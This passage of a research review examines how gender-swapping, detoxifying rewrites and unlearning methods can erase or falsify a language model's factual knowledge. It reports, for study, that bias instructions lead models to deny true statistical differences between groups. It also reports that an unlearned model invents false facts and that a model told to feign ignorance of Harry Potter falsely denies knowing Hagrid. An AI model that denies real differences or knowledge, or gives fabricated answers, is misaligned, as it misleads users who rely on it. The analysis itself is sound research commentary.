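In a related experiment, the researchers studied connections instead of neurons. For each type of prediction, they searched for a small set of connections that could achieve most of the model's performance with the rest disabled. The set they found for guessing gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun.

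The size of the effect depends on the method of silencing neurons. Setting the 50 neurons to their average value, a gentler change than setting them to zero, lowered the factual share in Llama only to 88.20 percent. In OLMo, it lowered the factual share from 90.07 to 57.53 percent, a larger drop than for stereotypes, which fell from 63.66 to 49.77 percent.

Veloso and Schütze changed finished models directly instead of rewriting their training text, and training on swapped text may alter a network in different ways. But if "nurse … she" and "sister … she" depend largely on the same parts of a model, then training that weakens the first will tend to weaken the second, even when every swapped sentence about sisters is correct. That would explain the loss for gendered nouns in DiFair.

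### Removing one signal and keeping the other

A model's stereotyped and factual gender signals may not overlap completely. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) edit a model's weights to try to remove the stereotyped signal and protect the factual one. They record the model's internal activity for 219 job titles with a stereotyped gender and 13 pairs of words with a factual one, such as king and queen. They then look for directions along which that activity varies with each kind of gender. They erase the directions associated with stereotypes, except those in which factual gender is much stronger.

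Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing the stereotyped signal would leave the factual one untouched if the two signals lie in perpendicular directions and are independent of each other once the model's activity is known. They consider this independence unlikely in a real model, so the practical version of their method uses an adjustable threshold and lacks this guarantee.

To measure the result, they use sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because ____" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". They fit the difference to human ratings of each noun:

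P(he) − P(she) ≈ aₛ · (stereotyped gender) + a_f · (factual gender) + b

Both ratings run from −1 for female to 1 for male. A good method should make aₛ small and keep a_f large. These are the results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters.

| Version | Effect of stereotypes (aₛ) | Effect of factual gender (a_f) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Earlier method | 0.069 | 0.090 |
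| Earlier method with improved erasure | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Dual debiasing | 0.140 | 0.209 |

The earlier method removed almost three quarters of both the stereotyped and the factual effect, as one would expect if the two signals were thoroughly mixed. Dual debiasing kept 63 percent of the factual effect, compared with 27 percent for the earlier method. But it also kept 53 percent of the stereotyped effect, so part of the improvement comes from erasing less overall. The improved erasure without special protection for facts separated the two about as well, cutting the stereotyped effect by 68 percent and the factual effect by 53 percent. The protection made a clearer difference in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where the stereotyped effect was similar with and without it (0.119 and 0.098), but the factual effect was 0.206 with it and 0.159 without.

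Limisiewicz and colleagues could partly separate factual gender from stereotypes because, as their measurements showed, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions inside that model, while stereotypes were spread thinly over many. Even so, in each layer they edited, erasing about 99 percent of the stereotyped signal also erased between 54 and 69 percent of the factual one. A word-swapping program doesn't attempt this separation, because its list doesn't mark "king" as different from "salesperson".

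### False alarms over harmless words

Edited training data can also blur the difference between abuse of a group and a harmless mention of it. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) examined this in classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. The classifiers were trained on data from a method whose name is easily confused with CDA. An editor changes a sexist sentence just enough to make it harmless, so its correct label changes too. This is meant to teach the classifier which words make the difference.

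These classifiers raised more false alarms than classifiers trained on the original data when sentences used gendered words or names of groups harmlessly. The problem was worst when the edits had concentrated on the words most closely tied to sexism or hate, and more varied edits reduced it. A classifier that treats "women" as a sign of sexism has something like a wrong definition, even if none of its training sentences are false. The study doesn't cover gender swapping in a language model's corpus, where there are no labels, but it suggests a risk in data where all the information lies in small changes to a few words.

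### Stereotypes that are also true statistics

The distinction between a fact and a stereotype is much less clear when the stereotype matches a true statistic. In many countries, most nurses are women. A model that denies this is wrong, but a model that assumes a particular nurse is a woman is stereotyping.

The tests differ on what counts as knowledge and what counts as bias. BiaScope counts "Females tend to live longer" as knowledge that a model should keep. To explain FAST, Chen and colleagues give the example of a bias that a mother is more likely to take care of the child, but surveys of how parents spend their time support this in most countries. Both are statements about averages. DiFair's questions avoid this problem, but its scoring does not. To get full marks on the neutral sentences, a model must give "he" and "she" equal probability for an unnamed bishop in 1650, when bishops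 were men.

CDA swaps gendered words in statistics as well as in sentences about individuals. Swapping "The nurse said she was tired" makes a model less likely to assume a nurse's gender, but swapping "Most nurses are women" produces a false statement. The exemption for named people doesn't prevent this.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind of knowledge in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They had found that a model that ignores all differences between groups could solve 32 of 37 earlier bias benchmarks. Their test has eight sets of 2,000 questions each. Four sets cover facts, including religion by country, United States law and the make-up of American occupations. One factual question is which group was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020. The other four sets cover values, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions would do more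 harm. In each set, the correct answer is that the groups differ for half of the questions and that they do not for the other half.

The test has two scores:

difference awareness = (real differences identified correctly) / (all questions with a real difference)

contextual awareness = (real differences identified correctly) / (those + differences claimed where there are none)

Suppose a model identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences between groups and claims 200 that don't exist. It scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. If it becomes more cautious, and identifies only 300 real differences and claims only 50 false ones, its contextual awareness rises to 0.86 but its difference awareness falls to 0.30. A test that counted only false claims about groups would show an improvement.

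Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, which did almost perfectly on older bias tests, rarely reached 0.75 on either score. Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models additional prompt instructions, such as to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, more for questions about values than for questions about facts. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could now answer that neither men nor women were. The exception was a set of questions about asylum, where the instructions may have made the models more likely to grant a claim.

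*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, the Japanese study from 2025, found a similar trade-off. Both studies changed only the prompt, so removing the added instruction would presumably bring back the right answer. They show that a general demand for equal treatment can suppress true answers, but they didn't test whether training on swapped text erases them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. Their method has the model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, then answer the question. They tested it on ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, with four sets of questions. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question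 set. One competing method showed the model a pair of solved examples from the same test.

The explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve the second step and sometimes made it worse. More importantly for true statistics, they used only the questions about values, leaving out the factual half because a wrong answer there might mean only that the model did not know the fact.

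That is the same ambiguity as in DiFair, and a two-step question might help to resolve it for swapped text. Researchers could train one model on swapped text and a matched control on the original, then ask both which group makes up most of an occupation. If the first model answered "neither" but gave the right figure after considering whether the groups differ, it would have kept the statistic but learned not to use it. If it still gave a wrong figure and the control did not, it would have lost the fact because of the swapping.

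## Rewriting toxic text with a language model

Swapping words from a list is enough to change "he" to "she", but it can't make an abusive paragraph polite, so developers give the whole passage to a language model and ask for a cleaner version. The rewriter that Qian and colleagues trained for group terms starts from a marked word. A detoxifying model has no marked word to start from, and may replace a slur, soften a threat or drop a clause anywhere in the text. Developers say that the new text keeps the meaning of the old, but their main evidence is usually a similarity score, which is a poor test of whether the rewrite kept the facts.

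### From an abusive post to a training text

Shao and colleagues start with a collection of hate speech and rewrite it in three steps:

1. A prompt asks Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". It does not ask the model to keep the facts.
2. While this model writes, an even smaller model, trained on the hate speech itself, predicts the same next word. The program lowers the scores of words that the toxic model favors more than the rewriter does.
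3. The program produces 18 versions of each post, three at each of six levels of randomness, and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

No separate step marks the toxic parts of a post. The program detects them during writing, by how much the two models' predictions differ. If δ is the size of that difference, then

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

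new score of a word = old score − α · |toxic model's score for it|

When the two models agree, α is close to 0 and almost nothing changes. A larger α increases the penalty and applies it to more words, from a minimum of ten up to half the vocabulary.

To test the rewritten posts, Shao and colleagues trained several existing models further on 640 of them. They had each model continue a set of prompts about social groups, 25 times per prompt. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity classifier. The same classifier had helped choose the rewrites, so this measure may somewhat favor the method.

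The toxicity probability of GPT2-XL fell from 0.54 in the unmodified model to 0.18. The paper's summary understates this reduction by giving the starting value as 0.42, which is the score of the two best competing methods. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Toxicity probability, before and after | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
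| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 0.54, 0.18 | 31.81%, 30.83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59, 0.16 | 40.89%, 38.60% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79, 0.16 | 34.10%, 32.79% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59, 0.13 | 39.26%, 35.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39, 0.20 | 49.38%, 46.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55, 0.20 | 47.22%, 44.21% |

All six models lost between 1 and 4.2 points of accuracy. Shao and colleagues call the effect on such tasks negligible. They did not train a matched control on the original posts, so the rewriting may not be the cause.

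MMLU is their only test of knowledge. They also measured the perplexity and variety of the trained models' writing, as signs of usefulness, and both got worse. For GPT2-XL, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the number of different word pairs relative to length fell by about half. Their only measure of whether the rewrites preserve meaning is their average similarity to the original posts, which was about 0.87 in one version of the pipeline. They did not check facts, and they acknowledge the lack of a systematic human evaluation.

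Some of the printed rewrites change the meaning. In one post, the writer swears that foreigners infuriate him. The rewrite says the opposite: "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on". Another rewrite turns a threat to stab the members of a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly", and omits the family's religion. These few printed examples are not enough to estimate an error rate.

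A faithful rewrite can also do damage. One post used a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, and the program changed it to "the Jews have taken control". The rewrite removed the slur but kept the conspiracy theory, now in the neutral tone of a news report. If a model can use abusive language as a sign that a document is unreliable, polite wording removes that sign. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes models more likely to learn the claim.

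### What a similarity score measures

To compare two texts, an embedding model turns each into a list of several hundred or more numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = g(a) · g(b) / (|g(a)| · |g(b)|)

Here g(a) is the arrow for text a. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts that discuss the same topic in similar words usually have arrows that point nearly the same way. *BERTScore*, another common measure, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarity scores.

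A history of the civil rights movement might contain this invented sentence: "In 1963 the sheriff called the marchers vermin and did not stop the mob that attacked them." A rewrite that removes the harmful language can keep the topic and most of the words.

| What changes | Rewritten sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Who did what | In 1963 the sheriff called the mob vermin and did not stop the marchers who attacked it. |
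| A negation | In 1963 the sheriff called the marchers vermin and stopped the mob that attacked them. |
| The reported insult | In 1963 the sheriff criticized the marchers and did not stop the mob that attacked them. |

The first rewrite turns the victims into attackers, and the second has the sheriff stepping in when he actually stood by. A detoxifying program is probably meant to produce rewrites like the third, because it removes the only offensive word. But the original sentence reported abuse without being abusive itself, and the third rewrite replaces an official's contempt for the marchers with an ordinary disagreement.

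A rewrite can score as very similar to the original even when it changes the meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program that compares rewritten instructions with the originals and flags pairs that score below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the pair scored 0.96. The 56 broken rewrites scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, while 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Because these ranges overlap, a stricter threshold would not have helped much. The program did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

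Changing one word is often enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful restatement can use entirely different words. In Frias's examples, typical reversals shared far more words with the original than full restatements did. Across nine set-ups of embedding models and 20 sentences, the reversal was always closer to the original than the faithful restatement was. Embeddings still seem to contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher about 79 to 90 percent of the time. However, the test sets were small, and the failed program used a different embedding model from the one in Shao and colleagues' pipeline.

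Two other papers report the same weakness. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two almost identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to researchers defining similarity mainly by topic, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar because both are about the color of a horse.

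In a detoxification pipeline, the score also helps to choose the text that the model will learn from. Shao and colleagues give equal weight to low toxicity and similarity:

combined score = 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity

Here is how this could work for the sentence about the sheriff, with invented scores.

| Version | Toxicity | Similarity | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original wording | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
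| A mob attacked protesters in 1963. The sheriff, who had likened them to pests, let it happen. | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| In 1963 the sheriff criticized the marchers and stopped the mob that attacked them. | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.935 |

The last version gets the highest score, although it is wrong about both the insult and the attack. The second version is accurate, but its new wording lowers its score.

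The similarity score can reveal little, as Shao and colleagues' own results show. They compared the pipeline with and without the penalty on toxic words, choosing one rewrite at random instead of the best of several. The penalty cut the toxicity probability of the trained GPT2-XL from 0.48 to 0.26, but the average similarity of the rewrites barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.847. Either the penalty changed only the tone, or it changed the content in ways the score did not detect.

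### Asking the rewriter to keep the facts

Jiang and colleagues' general method, Generative Data Refinement, uses a language model to change a text as little as possible while making it meet some condition, such as containing no private data or no abuse. For detoxification, they took 100,000 pairs of messages from a political board on 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and sexism. They prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to list any true facts in each pair, write a question and answer about each fact, and then rewrite the messages inoffensively while preserving those facts. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.13.

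Unlike Shao and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn facts from the rewritten text. They trained a small Gemini model on the rewritten messages and then quizzed it on 5,000 of the questions. It answered 92 percent correctly, more than before the training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the rewriting preserved information from the toxic original.

The result shows that some facts survived, but the quiz is a weak test of how many were lost or altered. The model that rewrote each message also wrote the questions, so a fact it overlooked could be missing from both the rewrite and the quiz. If it misread a message, its mistake could become the quiz's correct answer. One 4chan user wrote that mining companies would move their operations to Africa if a tax made them uncompetitive. The quiz question is "Where do multinational mining companies operate?" and its answer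 is "Africa". Other questions, such as whether California's weather is generally considered good, are easy to answer without reading 4chan. Jiang and colleagues also report no result for a model trained on the original messages, which would have shown how much harder the rewriting made the quiz.

In one example, a user accuses another of wanting foreigners to swarm the country and destroy its national identity. The rewrite instead tells the other person that "you are concerned about immigration and its potential impact on national identity", which attributes the accuser's opinion to the accused. The original reply mentions various groups "and other Europeans", which the rewrite changes to "Slavic, Chinese, and other European countries". Another rewrite states politely that 49 percent of voters in England lean left and that none of them voted for Brexit. The original message made much the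 same claim, and the rewrite kept it even though the prompt demanded true facts.

Removing private data can deliberately put false statements into the text. In the experiment with invented companies, the prompt requires a specific new name, not a placeholder, for each incoming chief executive. A statement that Samuel Chen will take over Anantara Consulting therefore becomes one that Isabella Rodriguez will. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the trained model gave the invented names, but if it consistently named Rodriguez, it had learned something false.

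One test, with more than 20,000 sentences, measured one kind of unnecessary change. The rewriter had to replace private numbers, such as passport numbers, and leave harmless ones alone, such as the volume of a lake on Mars. It removed 99 percent of the private data, but about one in five of the numbers it replaced was harmless. The test deliberately used harmless numbers that looked like private ones, so the rate in ordinary text should be lower. In code, the rewriter occasionally replaced a variable with a made-up value, which can break the program.

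### Counting errors in rewritten pages

The closest thing to an error count for a large training corpus comes from work on text quality, not toxicity. Developers are running short of good web text, so some have a model rewrite mediocre pages to make them usable. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small model to do this, rewarding it for quality, similarity, structure and length. They then checked whether its rewrites of 30,000 pages supported, omitted or contradicted the key points of the originals. The model preserved 95 percent of the key points and omitted up to 92 percent fewer than WRAP and ReWire, two earlier methods that rely on prompting alone.

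A 5 percent loss is small for one page, but it adds up over the 72 billion tokens the rewriter processed. Yu and Xiong also trained models from scratch on equal parts of original and rewritten text. The table gives the models' scores on five tests of world knowledge, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
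| Original pages only | 0.201 | 0.287 | 0.365 |
| With WRAP rewrites | 0.201 | 0.276 | 0.353 |
| With ReWire rewrites | 0.212 | 0.312 | 0.377 |
| With RePro rewrites (one-billion-parameter rewriter) | 0.221 | 0.298 | 0.372 |

WRAP lowered the score slightly in the two larger models, and the other methods raised it at every size, so rewriting doesn't necessarily make a model less knowledgeable. But the scores don't match how many key points each method kept, since ReWire omitted more than RePro and still scored higher in the two larger models. ReWire uses a rewriter with 70 billion parameters, which may have added correct facts, and its text came from a larger set of pages. The models trained on rewrites also saw twice as much distinct text as the model in the first row, so their scores reflect both the benefit of extra text and any harm from errors in it.

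*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses similarity scores and also measures, for 1,000 documents, how many of the people, places and organizations named in the original reappear in the new version. This would catch a program that deleted Queen Victoria's name, but not one that kept all the names and switched who had done what.

Some evidence also comes from rewriting instruction data, the example questions and answers used to teach models to respond to users. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite an ordinary instruction dataset with four methods. They trained four models on each version and on the original, then gave them seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Three models had higher average scores with every rewritten version, and the largest gain was about 5 points, for Qwen2.5-7B.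 The fourth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost about 0.3 points on average with two of the methods. On MMLU, the changes across all four models ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.4. Simple paraphrasing lowered every model's MMLU score, but by so little that chance could explain it.

Like the general tests of gender-swapped models, these tests and Shao and colleagues' MMLU scores could easily miss facts that the rewriting had changed. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count the factual errors in model-rewritten training text and isolate their effect on a model's factual knowledge. The experiments with deliberately false documents do not measure this effect, because they repeat one falsehood many times, while a rewriter may make a different mistake on every page.

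### The case for leaving toxic text in

A developer can avoid these errors by leaving the abusive text in the corpus and controlling the model's behavior later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests this with Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of clean web text constant and added different amounts of 4chan posts, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the total in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

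The researchers reason that a model can suppress abuse more precisely if it has learned to recognize it. In a toy experiment, they trained a tiny network on more patterns than it had dimensions to represent them, so the patterns had to share dimensions. A rare pattern overlapped more with the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. Because of such overlap, pushing a model away from toxicity may disturb unrelated abilities if toxicity is rare in the training text. When Olmo-1B's training data included 4chan posts, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point better on average.

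The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity during text generation. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| 10 percent 4chan posts | 49.50 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic without steering but much less toxic with it. Weak steering barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text, but strong steering harmed its predictions more than the clean model's. The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10 percent of the training data. DPO, a common method of training models on human preferences, also worked better on the model trained with the 10 percent mixture, lowering toxicity to 27.45, compared with 38.86 for the clean model.

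The toxic posts had little measured effect on general knowledge. For models trained on equal amounts of text, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2 percent with no 4chan posts to 32.8 percent with 20 percent, then fell to 31.4 percent with 25 percent. These scores are close to guessing, as expected for such a small model, so the test could not have detected much damage. The benefit also depends on the later correction, without which the model would produce more abuse. The experiment did not include a model trained on the same 4chan posts after detoxification for comparison.

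Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, make a broader case against removing text. They trained models of up to seven billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without the usual filters. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text better when trained on the whole sample than on any of five filtered versions, but small models did not. Large models even benefited from added pages with all the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared on the same page.

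This took many passes through the same text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in their source, a model trained on unfiltered text would overtake one trained on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Their filters target foreign languages, repetition and low quality, not toxicity, and they mainly measure how well a model predicts text. The results support keeping low-quality text when computing power is plentiful, but provide little evidence on whether abusive text is harmless.

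They also expect large models to cope with junk but not with fluent falsehoods. They did not test this, but it agrees with Tian and Rizoiu's results on false capitals. In a brief check of web pages related to exam questions, they found at least ten times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it. Raw web text may therefore be safer than it looks, because much of the bad text in it is easy to tell apart from the good, whereas a rewriter's mistakes are fluent falsehoods.

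## Replacing facts so that a model forgets them

Rewriting programs usually corrupt facts by accident, but some researchers have deliberately put generic or false content into training text to displace a model's knowledge. One team tried to make an already trained model forget the Harry Potter books. Another trained models on text without certain biology papers, then added false versions of the papers to see whether that would work better than leaving the papers out.

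### From Harry to Jon

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, worked with the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They wanted it to behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books, without retraining it from scratch. The original training took more than 184,000 hours of processor time, and their method took about one hour.

Penalizing the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books works poorly, because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If Harry says "My name is Harry", the penalty damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". Training also has to give the model something else to predict, because after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", making "Ron" less probable only makes "Hermione" the most probable next word.

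Eldan and Russinovich took the alternatives from a dictionary. They had GPT-4 read random passages, pick out expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic substitute for each. The result had about 1,500 entries, such as "Harry" to "Jon", "Hogwarts" to "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" to "Skyball". They used it in three steps:

1. A program replaces the listed terms in a passage.
2. The original model reads the altered passage and predicts each next word.
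3. The model trains on the unaltered passage, with those predictions as the correct answers.

The original model continues "Harry Potter studies" with "magic". If an ordinary name replaces Harry's, it might continue with "art" instead, and the training teaches it to give that answer for Harry too. This is meant to break the link between Harry and magic, so the input has to keep the real names. If "Jon" replaced "Harry" in the input as well, the model could keep the whole story with Jon as its hero, much as a name-swapped corpus attributes Queen Victoria's reign to King Victor.

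A second technique strengthened the effect. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it brought up Ron and Hermione at the slightest hint. If a word scores higher in this copy, it probably belongs to the books, so they lowered its score:

target score = g − 5 · max(0, r − g)

Here g is the word's score when the original model reads the altered passage, and r is its score when the specialized copy reads the unaltered one. To use invented numbers, if "magic" has g = 6 and r = 9, its new score is 6 − 15 = −9. If "art" has g = 5 and r = 4, its score stays at 5 and it becomes the target.

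### A character with two names

The dictionary produced a contradiction in sentences like this one:

Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is Harry".

In the altered passage, Jon goes up and introduces himself, so the model predicts "Jon" as the last word. Training then uses that prediction as the target for the original sentence, where the speaker is Harry. In effect, the model trains on a sentence in which Harry says his name is Jon.

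Eldan and Russinovich found that this did make the model's own writing inconsistent, though they give no examples or counts. The inconsistency is the same kind as in "Onelki Garcia … she", so their remark is direct but informal evidence that a model can learn an incoherent association from such text.

They made two corrections. First, within each 512-token training block, they stopped training the model to predict a listed term that had already appeared, such as the "Harry" at the end of the sentence above. Second, they lowered the score of a term's substitute once the term had appeared. This presumably covers places where the book has another word, such as "he", but the model would have predicted "Jon".

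Even after the corrections, the targets did not fit the story perfectly. Eldan and Russinovich print a sample of the training data in which one "Harry", in a scene with Ron and Hermione, has the target "Jack". Some mismatch is unavoidable because the method pairs passages about wizards with ordinary continuations.

### What the model still knew

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts meant to elicit information from the books, and used GPT-4 to rate how much familiarity with them each answer showed. They also ran seven general tests of reasoning, reading and science. In another experiment, they used the dictionary without the specialized copy and looked for settings that reduced familiarity by the same amount. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

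| Measure | Original model | Full method | Dictionary alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity with the books | 0.290 | 0.007 | about the same as the full method |
| Average of seven general tests | 61.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| WinoGrande, one of the seven | 66.3% | 65.7% | 61% |

The full method reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Using the dictionary alone reduced it about twice as much, with the largest drop on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. A model that had learned to confuse Harry with Jon might well do worse on this test, but Eldan and Russinovich did not investigate the cause.

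*Who's Harry Potter?* presents the stable scores as a success, whereas *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) calls them unsurprising because the books are a tiny part of Llama 2's training text. Damage is more likely in related subjects, which the seven tests barely cover. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested some of these subjects and found that the model had also lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

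The model had forgotten much less about the books than the familiarity score suggests. Lynch and colleagues point out that a high score requires the books' special vocabulary, which the training had taught the model to avoid, so they asked trivia questions instead. The altered model did better than the original on short-answer questions and nearly as well when choosing between two answers. On easy questions, simple classifiers could identify the right answer equally well from either model's internal activity. The training seems to have changed how the model continues a story much more than which facts it can recall.

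When the model got things wrong, it made up answers. It described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director", gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends, and placed Snape in the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The training had probably made the usual answers improbable, so the model produced whatever else seemed likely to come next. A dictionary that maps one name to another is an unlikely source for these claims.

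The model's invented facts also changed from one answer to the next. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) put ten queries to the model. Two answers named Harry Potter outright and two came close. One answer credited the series to Terry Pratchett and another to Michael Scott, while the answer to a later query, outside the ten, correctly named J.K. Rowling. "Mudblood", an insult in the books, was a magical creature in one answer and a low-level video game player in another. Ten queries are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the model had not learned one consistent wrong answer to these questions.

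### False documents on top of filtering

The second experiment is part of *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents on a potentially dangerous area of biology. They reasoned that if not knowing the subject makes a model safer, learning false information about it might make the model even safer.

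The researchers took a collection of 24,453 papers on the subject and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite them in two ways. One version was meant to look plausible to non-experts. It changed names, numbers and specialist terms, sometimes to made-up words, but left common knowledge alone. The other, more radical version kept the subject of each paragraph and replaced the rest with misplaced school biology, until the text was close to nonsense. The researchers then trained two filtered models, each with one version of the documents mixed into the last stage of training.

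Filtering alone had removed much of the targeted knowledge. The scores below come from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model trained on unfiltered text. The first two rows use questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 percent. For the second row, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

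| Test | Unfiltered text | Strictest filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted knowledge, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Targeted knowledge, options not shown | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing evidence that adding false biology documents improved on filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the targeted knowledge. They show the size of the changes only in a chart, which includes general knowledge. They do not discuss the general-knowledge results, and the model card lists the two models without scores, so it is hard to say whether the false documents reduced the models' general knowledge.

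O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false text raised scores by making the models familiar enough with the language of the field to exploit clues in the test. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer gave 46 percent, and three other models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers had removed those 405 questions from the multiple-choice test, but weaker clues may remain. Scores may also have risen because the rewriting left some true statements in place, especially in the version that was supposed to preserve common knowledge.

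They also suspect that the documents didn't give the models a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude altered each passage separately. Claude might change a measurement from 10 to 15 in one paper and to 40 in the next. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts using documents that were much more consistent.

The plausible version resembles the output of a careless detoxification program, with fluent errors that differ from page to page. The result suggests that such errors may leave a model uninformed rather than misinformed. But the evidence is weak, because the filter had left little correct knowledge to corrupt and the test could easily have missed a false belief. On questions with four options, a model that has learned one of the wrong options is never right, whereas guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. But if the falsehood it learned is not among the options, it has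 to pick something else, and its score may look like guessing. Claude's substitutes, some of them invented words, would seldom have matched an option.

### Ignorance compared with false belief

Tests of forgetting often treat a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance as equally acceptable. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the altered model should behave like one that never trained on the subject, and such a model might also make up an answer. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) instead sorts answers into correct recall, plausible but wrong content, and fabrication or incoherence. These categories still don't separate a guess from a false belief, since either can produce the same plausible error.

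The difference appears when a user asks more than once. The three hypothetical models below have lost the name of Harry Potter's author.

| Model | First answer | Answer to a reworded question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits ignorance | I don't know. | I don't know. |
| Guesses | Terry Pratchett | Michael Scott |
| Has a false belief | Terry Pratchett | Terry Pratchett |

After one answer, the user cannot tell the second model from the third. Repeating the question can reveal that the second is guessing. If it guesses evenly among ten authors, the chance that three answers agree is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. The third model gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again makes its error look more reliable, and the user needs another source to catch it. A false belief is therefore worse than a gap for anyone who relies on the model, even though both lose one mark on a test.

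A gap in a model's knowledge is easy to recognize only if the model outputs something like "I don't know." Shostack asked the Harry Potter model what a "muggle" was and told it not to make anything up. One reply correctly defined the word as a person without magic but wrongly named Terry Pratchett as the author of the books. A reader who recognized the definition would have had more reason to believe the wrong name.

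A model can also deny having knowledge that it still has. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports replies from an ordinary Llama 2 instructed to act as if it did not know the Harry Potter books. Asked about the character Hagrid, it answered, "I don't think I've ever heard of that before". This reply at least does not give the user a false fact about Hagrid.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that Eldan and Russinovich's method is not honest, because invented substitutes mislead people more than admitting uncertainty does. Training a model to say "I don't know" instead is not a simple remedy, because in preliminary experiments models associated the phrase with particular wordings of a question and often failed to use it when the question was rephrased.

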